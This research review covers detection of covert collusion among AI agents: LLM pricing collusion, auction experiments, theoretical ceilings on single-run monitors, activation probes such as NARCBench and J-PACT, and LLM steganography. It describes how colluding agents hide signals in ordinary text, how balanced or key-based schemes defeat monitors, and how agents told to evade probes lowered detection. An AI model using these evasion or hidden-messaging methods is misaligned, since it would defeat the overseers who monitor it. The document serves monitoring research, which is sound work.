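Pricing agents that exchange no messages are the best-studied case of coordination through incentives. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, the agents saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The original experiments used GPT-4. In February 2026, the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.2, in 21 runs. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, with a unit cost of 1.

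The price of 1.79 looks suspicious only when compared with two other prices, which Fish and colleagues calculated from their simulation's demand formula. At a price of 1.47, neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a one-off contest. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents' price was therefore about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

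The competitive price is what the firms would have charged in a run where they competed without looking beyond the current period. The researchers could calculate it because they had written the demand formula. In a real market, an overseer has to estimate it, and a mistake can change whether the firms appear to be colluding. By the same formula, two competing firms with a unit cost of about 1.37 would also charge 1.79. An outsider who sees the prices but not the costs could not tell these honest firms from the agents in the experiment.

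Whether one run can show collusion also depends on how collusion is defined. Fish and colleagues define it broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without a human designing them to do so. Under this definition, one trace and a reliable baseline are enough. They are not enough if collusion requires an agreement or a strategy of punishing rivals who cut their prices. The threat of punishment can keep prices high without being carried out, so the punishment may never appear in the trace.

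Fish and colleagues looked for such a strategy in two ways. First, they measured how agents responded to each other's prices in the GPT-4 runs. They did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but higher with the first. Agents given the first version also followed their rivals' prices more closely. When a rival's price was higher by 1, their own next price was higher by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.02 for agents given the second version. This is consistent with a system of rewards and punishments, but doesn't prove there was one.

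They also reset finished runs to an earlier period and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. In 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up over cost. This is evidence that worry about price wars helps keep prices up. They had to re-run the system to get it, because the original traces record only what the agents did with the plans they had.

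Agrawal and colleagues' auctions had the opposite pattern, with open agreement but prices close to the baseline. Five sellers and five buyers could each trade one lot of metal per round for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. Each of the first two conditions below had ten sessions.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval |
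|---|---|---|
| Sellers can message each other | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
| Sellers cannot message each other | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |

Sellers who could send messages urged each other to keep prices high, yet they traded only 52 cents above the baseline. A regulator who looked only at prices would have had little reason to suspect them. Their trade prices were $2.81 higher than those of sellers who could not communicate, but the intervals overlap, so these sessions are not firm evidence that messages raised the trade price. The messages had a clearer effect on asking prices, which stayed above $90 on average.

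The high prices in the last row are ambiguous too. In that condition, the sellers' chief executive warned them that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not maintain healthy profit margins. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this warning may have made each seller reluctant to lower its price, even without collusion. If so, an honest group of sellers under the same pressure would also have traded far above $90.

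Even the $90 baseline is partly a convention. With five lots for sale and five buyers, all ten agents could gain from trading at any price between $80 and $100, and economic theory does not single out the midpoint. Comparing prices with those from sessions that differ only in whether sellers can communicate is more informative than measuring their distance from $90, because it does not require choosing a baseline price.

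### Influence that the rules permit

One objection to using noninterference against collusion is that banning all influence would also forbid teamwork. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* calls the difficulty of separating useful cooperation from harmful collusion the "boundary problem" and warns that heavy penalties could discourage both.

Mohsin and Rahman test their monitors on honest groups that resemble colluders. In some, agents coordinate honestly through a private channel. In others, agents receive instructions to collude and refuse, or openly state a preference for one option. There are also groups that cost considerations openly push toward the option that colluders would favour. A more useful rule than a complete ban specifies which information may flow. In the routing task, the message may depend on the route but on nothing else in the record. Two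 records with the same route and different private bits must then lead to the same distribution of messages:

P(message | route, private bit) = P(message | route)

This is probabilistic noninterference again, limited to information that the task does not require. Even this rule can be too strict for an honest language model. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the honest sender's messages depended somewhat on the private bit, although it was not trying to leak anything. Pandey and colleagues therefore measure how much more the deployed sender reveals than an authorised one. They call the authorised sender "honest" only because it sets the standard, and its messages may still reveal private information.

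Noninterference can still allow for teamwork if someone writes down the permitted flows or approves a reference system. This is practical when a message has to convey one of 16 routes. It is much harder when agents draft a contract together, because almost anything one of them reads could be relevant to the others. Permissions broad enough to allow this work also leave room for covert signals in the permitted messages.

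### Banning the channel

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding a means of collusion rather than its effect, as competition authorities already do. Some tenders require each bidder to certify that it has not consulted its competitors. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, this makes prosecution easier, because a bidder who signs falsely can be charged with perjury. The European Commission took a related approach with container shipping companies that had been announcing future price rises in public. It made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, and did not fine them.

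The same change works for agents. An overseer has to compare several runs to tell whether messages between sellers raised the price, but needs only one run to tell whether the sellers exchanged messages at all. If the rule forbids all contact, a single message in the trace proves a violation, and the overseer needs no competitive baseline. The drawback is that the rule also forbids harmless contact, such as a seller wishing its rivals luck.

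An overseer cannot ban a channel that the task requires. The agents that Fish and colleagues studied, for example, could influence each other only through prices, which a market cannot work without. But an overseer can narrow such a channel. Pandey and colleagues reduce every routing message to a standard form that contains only the route. The receiver makes the same decisions as before, and the overseer can detect a message in any other form from one trace.

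A sender can still leak information by deliberately naming a wrong route, so the remaining leak depends on how often routing errors occur. If the private bit is equally often 0 and 1 on every route, the leak in bits per message is at most twice the error rate, a limit of 0.028 bits in the test. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, but it covers only the routing message. The ban does not stop agents from communicating through anything the trace does not record, such as the timing of their messages.

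### Evidence without proof

Single-run monitors are still useful when proof is impossible because an honest system could have produced the same trace. A trace that a colluding system produces in half of its runs and an honest system produces once in a million runs is strong evidence of collusion.

The evidence of collusion in a single run is usually weak. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) placed two agents with a hidden role among ordinary agents on a shared work channel. The two had to identify each other in public, and some pairs did so using messages that fitted the work. When pairs had received no advice on how to signal, monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the successful identifications, depending on the monitor, while also flagging 5% of the ordinary agents.

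The best of these monitors is nine times as likely to raise an alarm for a successful colluder as for an ordinary agent. If one agent in a hundred successfully colludes, about eleven out of twelve alarms would still be false. An alarm may therefore justify checking the agent's other messages or re-running the system with one input changed, but not imposing a fine.

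## How much one run can reveal

Xu measures how much evidence a single trace can hold. If we know how often honest and colluding systems produce each trace, we can calculate the highest balanced accuracy that any single-run monitor could reach. Researchers can then compare a monitor's accuracy with this limit to tell how much of its error comes from evidence the trace lacks and how much from evidence the monitor missed.

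### The ceiling and its proof

The calculation uses the total variation distance, or TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same trace. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from clean runs and P₁ the distribution of traces from violating runs. Every single-run monitor then obeys this limit:

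balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of traces for which the monitor raises an alarm. Its detection rate is P₁(A), and the share of clean runs it passes is 1 − P₀(A). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] / 2 = 1/2 + [P₁(A) − P₀(A)] / 2

The difference P₁(A) − P₀(A) cannot exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference. A monitor that decides partly by chance averages over several sets like A, so it cannot exceed TV either. A monitor reaches this limit if it flags exactly the traces that are more likely in a violating run than in a clean one. Statisticians have long known this inequality, as Xu acknowledges, but its use as a standard for judging AI monitors is new.

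Suppose, for example, that the two agents no longer share a secret key. Agent A puts the secret bit directly into its remark r, and agent B copies r into its action a. The bit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the overseer still sees only r and a.

| Pair (r, a) | Probability if honest | Probability if colluding |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 |
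| (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The two systems differ most in how often the remark and the action match. They always match in the colluding system but only half the time in the honest one, so TV is 1/2 and the ceiling is 75%. A monitor that flags every match reaches this ceiling because it catches all the collusive runs and passes half of the honest ones. A monitor that flags only (0, 0) catches half of the collusive runs and passes three quarters of the honest ones, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%.

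The ceiling is less informative about monitors that must keep false alarms rare. By the same proof, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV. With TV at 1/2 and a false alarm rate of 1%, that limits detection to at most 51% of collusive runs, but in this example a monitor can catch only 2%. Half of the honest pairs match, so the monitor has to ignore 49 of every 50 matches to keep false alarms at 1%. If the colluders instead confessed in half of their runs and looked honest in the rest, TV would again be 1/2, but a monitor could catch half of the collusive runs with no false alarms.

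### No proof is different from no evidence

No single trace can prove a breach of noninterference, but TV can still be above 0. A proof has to rule out every honest system that could have produced the trace, whereas TV compares how often two particular systems produce each trace. The invented cases below show how much provability and TV can differ.

| How the colluders behave | Can one trace prove collusion? | TV | Ceiling |
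|---|---|---|---|
| They use a fresh shared key | No | 0 | 50% |
| The action copies the remark, with no key | No | 0.5 | 75% |
| They write "Thanks" in 1% of runs and "Regards" in 99%, and honest agents do the reverse | No | 0.98 | 99% |
| They confess in 1% of runs and look honest in the rest | Yes, in 1% of runs | 0.01 | 50.5% |

A monitor would classify 99% of runs correctly if colluders nearly always wrote "Regards", even though no single run would prove that they colluded. Occasional confessions would prove collusion in the runs where they appear, but the monitor would learn almost nothing from the colluders' other runs.

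All these figures depend on the assumption that we know both systems. A researcher who builds a test can know them exactly, but an overseer of real agents has to estimate how honest agents write and often has no examples of how the overseen agents would write if they colluded.

### Monitors that fall short of the ceiling

Xu built a test in which TV is known to see how close language models come to the ceiling. The test is about leaks rather than collusion. An assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The assistant states a value, which is the customer's own in a clean run and another customer's in a leak. The monitor sees the request and the reply and either approves or blocks the session.

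Each of 40 kinds of detail has four interchangeable values. Each run draws two of the four, and a coin toss decides which is the customer's own. Leaked and correct values therefore have the same distribution, so TV is 0. To raise TV, Xu replaces some of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, as in "your delivery address is O+". If this happens in 30% of leaks, TV is exactly 0.3.

At a TV of 0, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. At a TV of 1, every leaked value was of the wrong kind. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that detail scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu calls the difference between the best possible score and a monitor's score the "oversight gap", which here ranged from 30 to 49 points. More capable models did not have noticeably smaller gaps, though a sample of nine models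 could reveal only a strong relationship.

Xu added an instruction asking seven of the models to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested detail. This raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. At a TV of 0, the instruction made no real difference (50.3% without it and 49.2% with it), as the bound requires.

The low scores may be a poor guide to how well today's best monitors perform. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind those of late 2026. Each verdict had to fit into 40 tokens (words or parts of words), so the models had no room to reason in writing first. The original instruction was also only to judge whether the session was safe to release, so a model that saw a blood group in an address field as a harmless glitch had some reason to approve the session. These limitations don't affect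 the ceiling, which applies to any monitor.

Longer transcripts did not help when TV was 0. When Xu placed the exchange in agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%. Having the models imagine a second run did not help either, although a real second run did. The correct answer in these cases is that the trace is inconclusive, but models given that option chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions.

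### Three reasons for a wrong verdict

A monitor can fall short of 100% because the trace lacks the evidence, because the monitor lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it fails to use what it knows. Xu gives each loss a size. Let TV_K be the largest difference in probability that a monitor could exploit with the knowledge it has. TV_K is never larger than TV, and the three losses add up to the whole shortfall:

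- irreducible loss = 1/2 − TV/2
- knowledge loss = (TV − TV_K)/2
- utilisation loss = 1/2 + TV_K/2 − balanced accuracy

In the example without a key, TV is 1/2, so every monitor has an irreducible loss of 25 points. Suppose an overseer suspects that the remark is a signal but doesn't know whether agent B copies it or does the opposite. They have no reason to flag matches rather than mismatches, so TV_K is 0 and the knowledge loss is another 25 points. An overseer who knows that B copies the remark but flags only (0, 0) has no knowledge loss and a utilisation loss of 12.5 points.

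To measure knowledge loss separately, Xu ran a version of the test in which a leaked value was always of the right kind but could be recognized because it was one particular item on the list. TV was again 1. A monitor could not work out from general knowledge of addresses which one indicated a leak, and the models scored 49.8%.

| Test | Average score | Irreducible loss | Knowledge loss | Utilisation loss |
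|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable values (TV = 0) | about 50% | 50 | 0 | about 0 |
| One valid value marks a leak (TV = 1) | 49.8% | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Wrong kind of value (TV = 1) | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Wrong kind of value, with the added instruction (TV = 1) | 83.8% | 0 | 0 | 16.2 |

The zeros for knowledge loss in the last two rows depend on the assumption that every model can recognize an address. This kind of assumption is safe for addresses and blood groups, but less safe for collusion, where a code that two agents have just invented resembles the list with one marked item. The evidence may be in the trace, but a monitor that has never seen the code has little information about where to look. A few examples of the code might help, even if a better model would not.

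### A biased test that two AI judges approved

The ceiling is useful only if TV has the value the researcher claims. For the first version of the benchmark, Xu wrote by hand the customer's own value and the leaked value for each kind of detail. Two leading AI models then checked whether a reader of one trace could tell which value was leaked. Both approved all 40 pairs without raising concerns.

In 28 of the pairs, one value was larger, later or of a higher tier than the other, and in 25 of those it was the leaked value. Flipping a fair coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 36,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, without knowing whose data they were.

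After the coin toss described above removed the bias, three of Xu's findings no longer held. One was that no method could help a certain model, but that model reached 79% on the corrected test. Another was that models scored 90% when they had the customer's true value to compare with. That score fell to 68.2%, because the models had partly been relying on the size of the values.

A judge may miss a clue in plausible examples, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Randomising the roles makes it possible to prove that there is no clue, and a simple count can expose a remaining bias. This also matters for collusion research, where many tests depend on honest and colluding agents looking alike.

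### Adding activations to the trace

When the trace is only text, an overseer might raise the ceiling by recording more, and the agents' activations are a promising addition. Extra information can never lower the ceiling, because a monitor can ignore it. An agent that encodes a secret with a key has to do some computation that an honest agent does not, so its activations may differ even if its text has exactly the same distribution. The ceiling could then be 50% for the text alone and much higher for the text and activations together.

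*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with NARCBench, a collection of simulated runs with four agents each. In the main part, the agents form a committee that decides, for example, which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusive version, two members have private instructions to favour the patient with the weaker medical case, because a major donor to the hospital wants that patient chosen. They agree on tactics in a private channel before the public discussion. There are 50 such scenarios, each with one collusive and one honest run. The researchers kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted as planned.

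They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. The probe finds the direction in activation space that best separates colluders from honest agents, and an agent's score is its position along that direction. Each run gives four scores, one per agent, which the researchers combined in several ways. They tried the highest score alone, and the average of the two highest minus the average of the two lowest. Another method measured how similar the four agents' activations were, without using the probe. No method was best in every setting. The highest score works well when one colluder stands out strongly, and the difference between the top and bottom pairs works well when two colluders stand out a little.

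On new committee scenarios, the best methods had an AUC of 1.00, a perfect ranking. The researchers also tested the probes, without retraining, on two kinds of run without committees. The first covered six other kinds of teamwork, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting. The second was blackjack, where one player counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet high, in a code the two invent anew for every game.

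| Model | Other teamwork: best method | Other teamwork: average of five methods | Blackjack: best method | Blackjack: average of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The figures for the best method are too favourable, because an overseer would have to pick a method before seeing the results. With GPT-OSS-20B, measuring similarity gave an AUC of 0.99 at blackjack, but the difference between pairs gave 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Detection is even harder at strict thresholds. On the other kinds of teamwork, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusive runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. That figure is rough because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, this part of NARCBench has at most 36 honest runs,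 so a rate of 1% can only mean no false alarms. With eight agents instead of four, AUC on these tasks ranged from 0.42 to 0.74.

The blackjack games also show how much a text monitor can gain from knowing what to look for. Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the table talk from 20 collusive and 20 honest games and varied how much help it received.

| Help given to Claude Sonnet 5 | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged | Balanced accuracy |
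|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to look for anything suspicious | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 75% |
| Examples from the committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 77.5% |
| The description and examples of coded table talk | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% |

The examples in the last row used different codes from the games, but they were enough to tell which of the 40 games were collusive. The text therefore contained the evidence, and the general instruction failed because the model didn't know what to look for. These codes were simple, such as a question for a low count and an enthusiastic remark for a high one. No example would have helped if the agents had used a fresh secret key. The probes have the advantage of doing nearly as well without any blackjack examples. Given the committee examples that the probes had learned from,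 Claude Sonnet 5 caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games.

Probes take little compute to run but require access to activations. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* notes that developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A regulator who has only text logs cannot use probes.

### What the probes had learned

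Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent followed them. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused. They simulated 2,500 committee runs and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with the model Qwen3-14B, and identified three ways published results can mislead.

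The most serious problem is that probes respond to the instructions agents receive. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their own runs using the NARCBench method, it did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46). They found the same fault in their reconstruction of AcMAS, a detector by Haowen Xu and colleagues (2026) that flags agents whose activations drift from those of normal agents. The reconstruction flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

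A probe trained with refusers among the honest examples mostly detected what the agents had been given to read. It caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. But a refuser's prompt also contains a note that it has decided not to take part, which the probe could detect. Mohsin and Rahman therefore passed the same messages through the model again with the instructions and the private messages deleted, and the AUC fell to 0.61. In three repetitions, with a different task or a different model, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

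In a further experiment, every agent received the same instructions and chose whether to join the collusion. A probe trained to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused cannot rely on the instructions, because they were the same for both groups.

| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
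| The same, with the instructions deleted (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers (AUC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the decision itself, but the probe for decisions is a weak monitor. It reached a 45% detection rate only when trained with extra honest examples, and its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons.

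The other two problems are about how researchers score a monitor. If they score a committee after the vote, the result is already in the trace. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.990 after the vote, but before it the rule had no votes to check. For two language models that read the public discussion, the AUC fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's committees have this flaw. The NARCBench paper is inconsistent on this point, since one passage describes reading activations during the discussion and another describes reading them at the final recommendation.

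Finally, a probe can beat a text monitor because the text contains little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each public message supported, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. This is an upper limit only for monitors that look at which side each agent takes, though Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a limit for any reader of the public record. In the same test, a simple word-count classifier caught 20% and one of the language models caught 25%, presumably from clues such as tone. The upper limit for all text monitors is unknown because nobody knows the TV between discussions with and without collusion.

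A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the overseer cannot see them, such as when an attacker has slipped them into an agent's input. It may also detect a goal that doesn't come from written instructions. Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on honest coordinators' replies, then gave both the same honest prompt. The probe trained with refusers distinguished agents running on the two copies with an AUC of 0.995, but at the threshold set on earlier data it also flagged 21% of the runs with the honest copy. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected traces of how colluders write rather than the goal itself.

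### Moving the comparison to training

A trained probe can classify a single run, but it depends on earlier comparisons. Researchers collected activations from colluding and honest agents, labelled them, and trained the probe to distinguish the two. In Xu's terms, this training reduces the knowledge loss but cannot reduce the irreducible loss, because the probe can only detect evidence that is in the trace it reads.

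The choice of groups determines what the probe learns. Rose and colleagues trained their basic probe on colluders and honest agents from the same collusive runs. They used the separate honest runs for evaluation and for training two of the five combined methods. The colluders and honest agents differed in their instructions, goals and decisions, and Mohsin and Rahman note that a probe may use any of these differences. Noninterference avoids this ambiguity by changing only the secret. The free-choice experiment comes close, since all the agents had the same instructions. But the agents chose whether to join, so those that joined may have differed in other ways from those that refused.

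Even labeling an agent a colluder can require comparing runs. Under Rose and colleagues' first definition, agents collude only if the harmful action would not have happened without their communication. Checking this requires running the system again without the communication, so they adopt a weaker definition that requires only communication followed by harmful actions.

Comparisons made in training are also a poor guide when new runs differ from the old ones. Mohsin and Rahman tested how well a probe transferred between committees and code reviews, in both directions. It still ranked runs well, with AUCs of 0.994 and 0.966, but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% and 4.0%. An overseer can correct the threshold with honest runs from the new task. Colluders that try to evade the probe are a harder problem. When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading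 their activations, the detection rate fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, it fell to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents had only been asked to evade the probe, not trained to do so.

Probes transferred worst when nobody had told the agents to collude. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a task in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a fault keeps them from sending enough of it to check. Rose and colleagues ran this task and counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Probes trained on instructed collusion had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.73 on this task. The agents mentioned coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and some may have judged badly rather than colluded. In the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, the agents colluded openly, so a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89,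 but Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing.

One way to avoid labelled examples is to compare the agents within the run. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, use a technique that translates an agent's activations into a list of words the model is inclined to say. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. The detector, J-PACT, measures how strongly each pair of agents shares a word, whatever the word is, and subtracts how strongly the two share it with the other agents. The run's score is the highest total for any pair.

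J-PACT reached an average AUC of 0.921 on NARCBench's committees, where trained probes reached 0.993. At blackjack, J-PACT reached 0.991. With four agents, it can only divide them into two pairs, one of which is colluding. It cannot tell which one, because the outsiders to each pair are the other pair. In NARCBench, all colluders have instructions and no honest agent does, so J-PACT's scores may partly reflect the instructions.

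J-PACT uses the other agents as its standard of honest behaviour, which works only if honest agents are interchangeable. Two honest code reviewers share ideas that the developer does not, and J-PACT can wrongly flag this as collusion. On NARCBench's other kinds of teamwork, where agents have different jobs and J-PACT has only one observation of each, its AUC was 0.519, compared with 0.729 for the trained probes.

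## What an observer learns from watching many runs

An overseer who cannot use probes may still have thousands of text logs. The overseer can work out from enough runs of one system how often the agents send each message and take each action, and can then detect collusion that changes those frequencies. But agents can pass on a lot of information without changing the frequencies, and no number of runs will reveal collusion that does this.

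### Hidden messages with an ordinary distribution

In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) imagines two prisoners, Alice and Bob, whose letters all pass through a warden, Eve. Alice either writes ordinary letters or hides messages in them with a secret key that she shares with Bob. Eve knows the method and how often each letter would occur in either case, but not the key. She has to decide from the letters whether Alice is hiding messages.

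Cachin measures how far apart the explanations are with relative entropy:

D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability of letter x if Alice is writing normally, and Q(x) is its probability if she is hiding something. D is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a method with D = 0 perfectly secure, because reading a letter gives Eve no advantage over guessing. If the letters are independent and Alice uses a new part of the key for each, reading a thousand of them gives Eve no advantage either.

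The one-time pad is perfectly secure if ordinary letters are strings of random bits. But, as Cachin points out, no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. A useful method has to imitate what people really write, and for a long time this seemed unachievable. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argued that a perfectly secure method for complex material such as digital media would probably never be built, because nobody knows the exact distribution of such material.

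Language models weaken that objection. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so software that can read those probabilities has an exact description of the model's ordinary writing. According to Denamganaï, language models make undetectable steganography practical, although every such scheme needs something that only the two parties share.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that every perfectly secure method comes from a coupling, which is a way of linking two random quantities without changing how often each value of either one occurs. In steganography, the coupling links the hidden message to the visible text, and the tightest coupling hides the most information. In this setting, the sender and receiver need a secure channel to agree on a key beforehand, as *Computing Low-Entropy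 Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) notes. Two agents that have never had such a channel would have to obtain a key some other way.

### Why the overseer needs the right pairs

Pandey and colleagues use couplings to work out what an overseer can rule out. Their sender leaks private information from its own records without needing a key. The overseer knows exactly how often each secret and each message occurs, which is more than any finite archive of logs could establish, but it has no trusted record of which secret went with which message.

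Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the sender ends two thirds of its messages with "Thanks" and one third with "Regards". The overseer knows these frequencies, but many joint distributions (couplings) of the bit and the sign-off are consistent with them. This table shows two.

| Secret | "Thanks", no leak | "Regards", no leak | "Thanks", largest leak | "Regards", largest leak |
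|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A sender that ignores the secret produces the "no leak" columns. The other sender always writes "Thanks" when the secret is 0, and writes "Regards" two thirds of the time when it is 1. Anyone who knows this pattern can guess the secret correctly five times out of six. The totals for "Thanks" and "Regards" are the same for both senders, so even a million messages would not help the overseer tell them apart.

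Mutual information gives the size of the leak in bits:

I(secret; message) = H(secret) + H(message) − H(secret, message)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, so a leak of one bit would reveal this secret completely. The overseer can calculate the first two terms from what it knows, but the last depends on the coupling. In this example, the leak is 0 for one sender and 0.459 bits for the other. A sender that mixes the two habits can leak any amount in between, so the overseer can only conclude that the leak is between 0 and 0.459 bits.

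The interval shrinks to a point only if either the secret or the message never varies, in which case only one coupling is possible and nothing leaks. If the receiver is a fixed program that acts only on the message, watching it does not narrow the interval, because its actions depend on the secret only through messages the overseer has already seen.

An overseer may also know what each message was supposed to convey. In the routing task, where one agent tells another which of 16 routes to send an incident down, Pandey and colleagues let the overseer see the correct route alongside every message. The route accounts for four bits of legitimate information. The sender's choice between two equivalent phrasings can carry one more, so the total is between four and five bits. The overseer can determine the exact total only if, for every route, knowing the route determines either the rest of the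 private record or the entire message. If the sender makes no routing errors, restricting messages to a standard form ensures that the route determines the entire message.

Longer records help the observer in one respect, because a sender that wants to stay hidden has to reproduce the distribution of an honest sender's whole record. Suppose an honest sender chooses between two phrasings by a fresh coin toss each time, so that two messages in a row match half the time. If a leaking sender's two messages always match, the pairs differ from honest ones even though each message looks normal on its own. A sender can cause this kind of repetition by signaling a lasting secret, such as a patient's diagnosis, in every message.

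But if the sender reproduces the distribution of the whole record, watching for longer increases the uncertainty. In the "Thanks" example, the largest possible leak over two independent rounds is 1.099 bits, more than twice the limit for one round. It rises to 1.394 bits if the sender knows both secrets before writing the first message.

An overseer with trusted pairs, each showing a private bit and the message sent with it, could soon tell the two routing senders apart, as in the shared-key example when the trace includes the secret. Only a fresh key shared with the receiver, as in the one-time pad, would still defeat this check.

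### The routing experiment

Pandey and colleagues tested these limits with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They wrote 64 incident records, four for each route, and set a private bit to 0 in two of the four and to 1 in the other two. The honest sender had instructions not to disclose the administrative details that contained the bit. The leaking sender used the same model and instructions, but signalled the bit by choosing which of its ordinary replies to send.

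The public rule for reading the bit was right in 74% of rounds when the leaking sender could reject at most one reply per message. This rose to 96.5% with up to four rejections and to 100% with up to 16, with almost no loss of routing accuracy. The same rule was right 49.9% of the time on honest messages.

The researchers then tested how well several monitors could distinguish leaking messages from honest ones. They also tested a sender that balances its choices so that, on each route, every message occurs about as often as it would from the honest sender. They added this sender after the main experiment and built it from the replies they had already collected.

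| What the monitor uses | Messages per verdict | AUC, selecting sender | AUC, balanced sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the message | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How surprising the model finds the text | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Knowledge of the selection method | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knowledge of the selection method | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The true private bit and the code | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

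General-purpose monitors did no better than guessing. A monitor that knew exactly how the selecting sender worked did somewhat better than guessing when given one message, and very well when given 16. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 36 of 64 groups of leaking messages and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest groups. These figures are rough because there were so few groups. A real overseer would probably do worse, because it would lack some of the information this monitor had, including the model's probabilities for every possible record.

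The informed monitor succeeded because the honest sender revealed information it had been told to withhold. It stated at least one administrative detail in 18.8% of its messages, and others contained subtler clues. When a message hints at the private bit, a monitor can check whether the suspected code gives the same answer. The two agree only by chance in honest messages, but more often than chance in the selecting sender's messages. The hints therefore supply some of the pairs that the overseer lacks.

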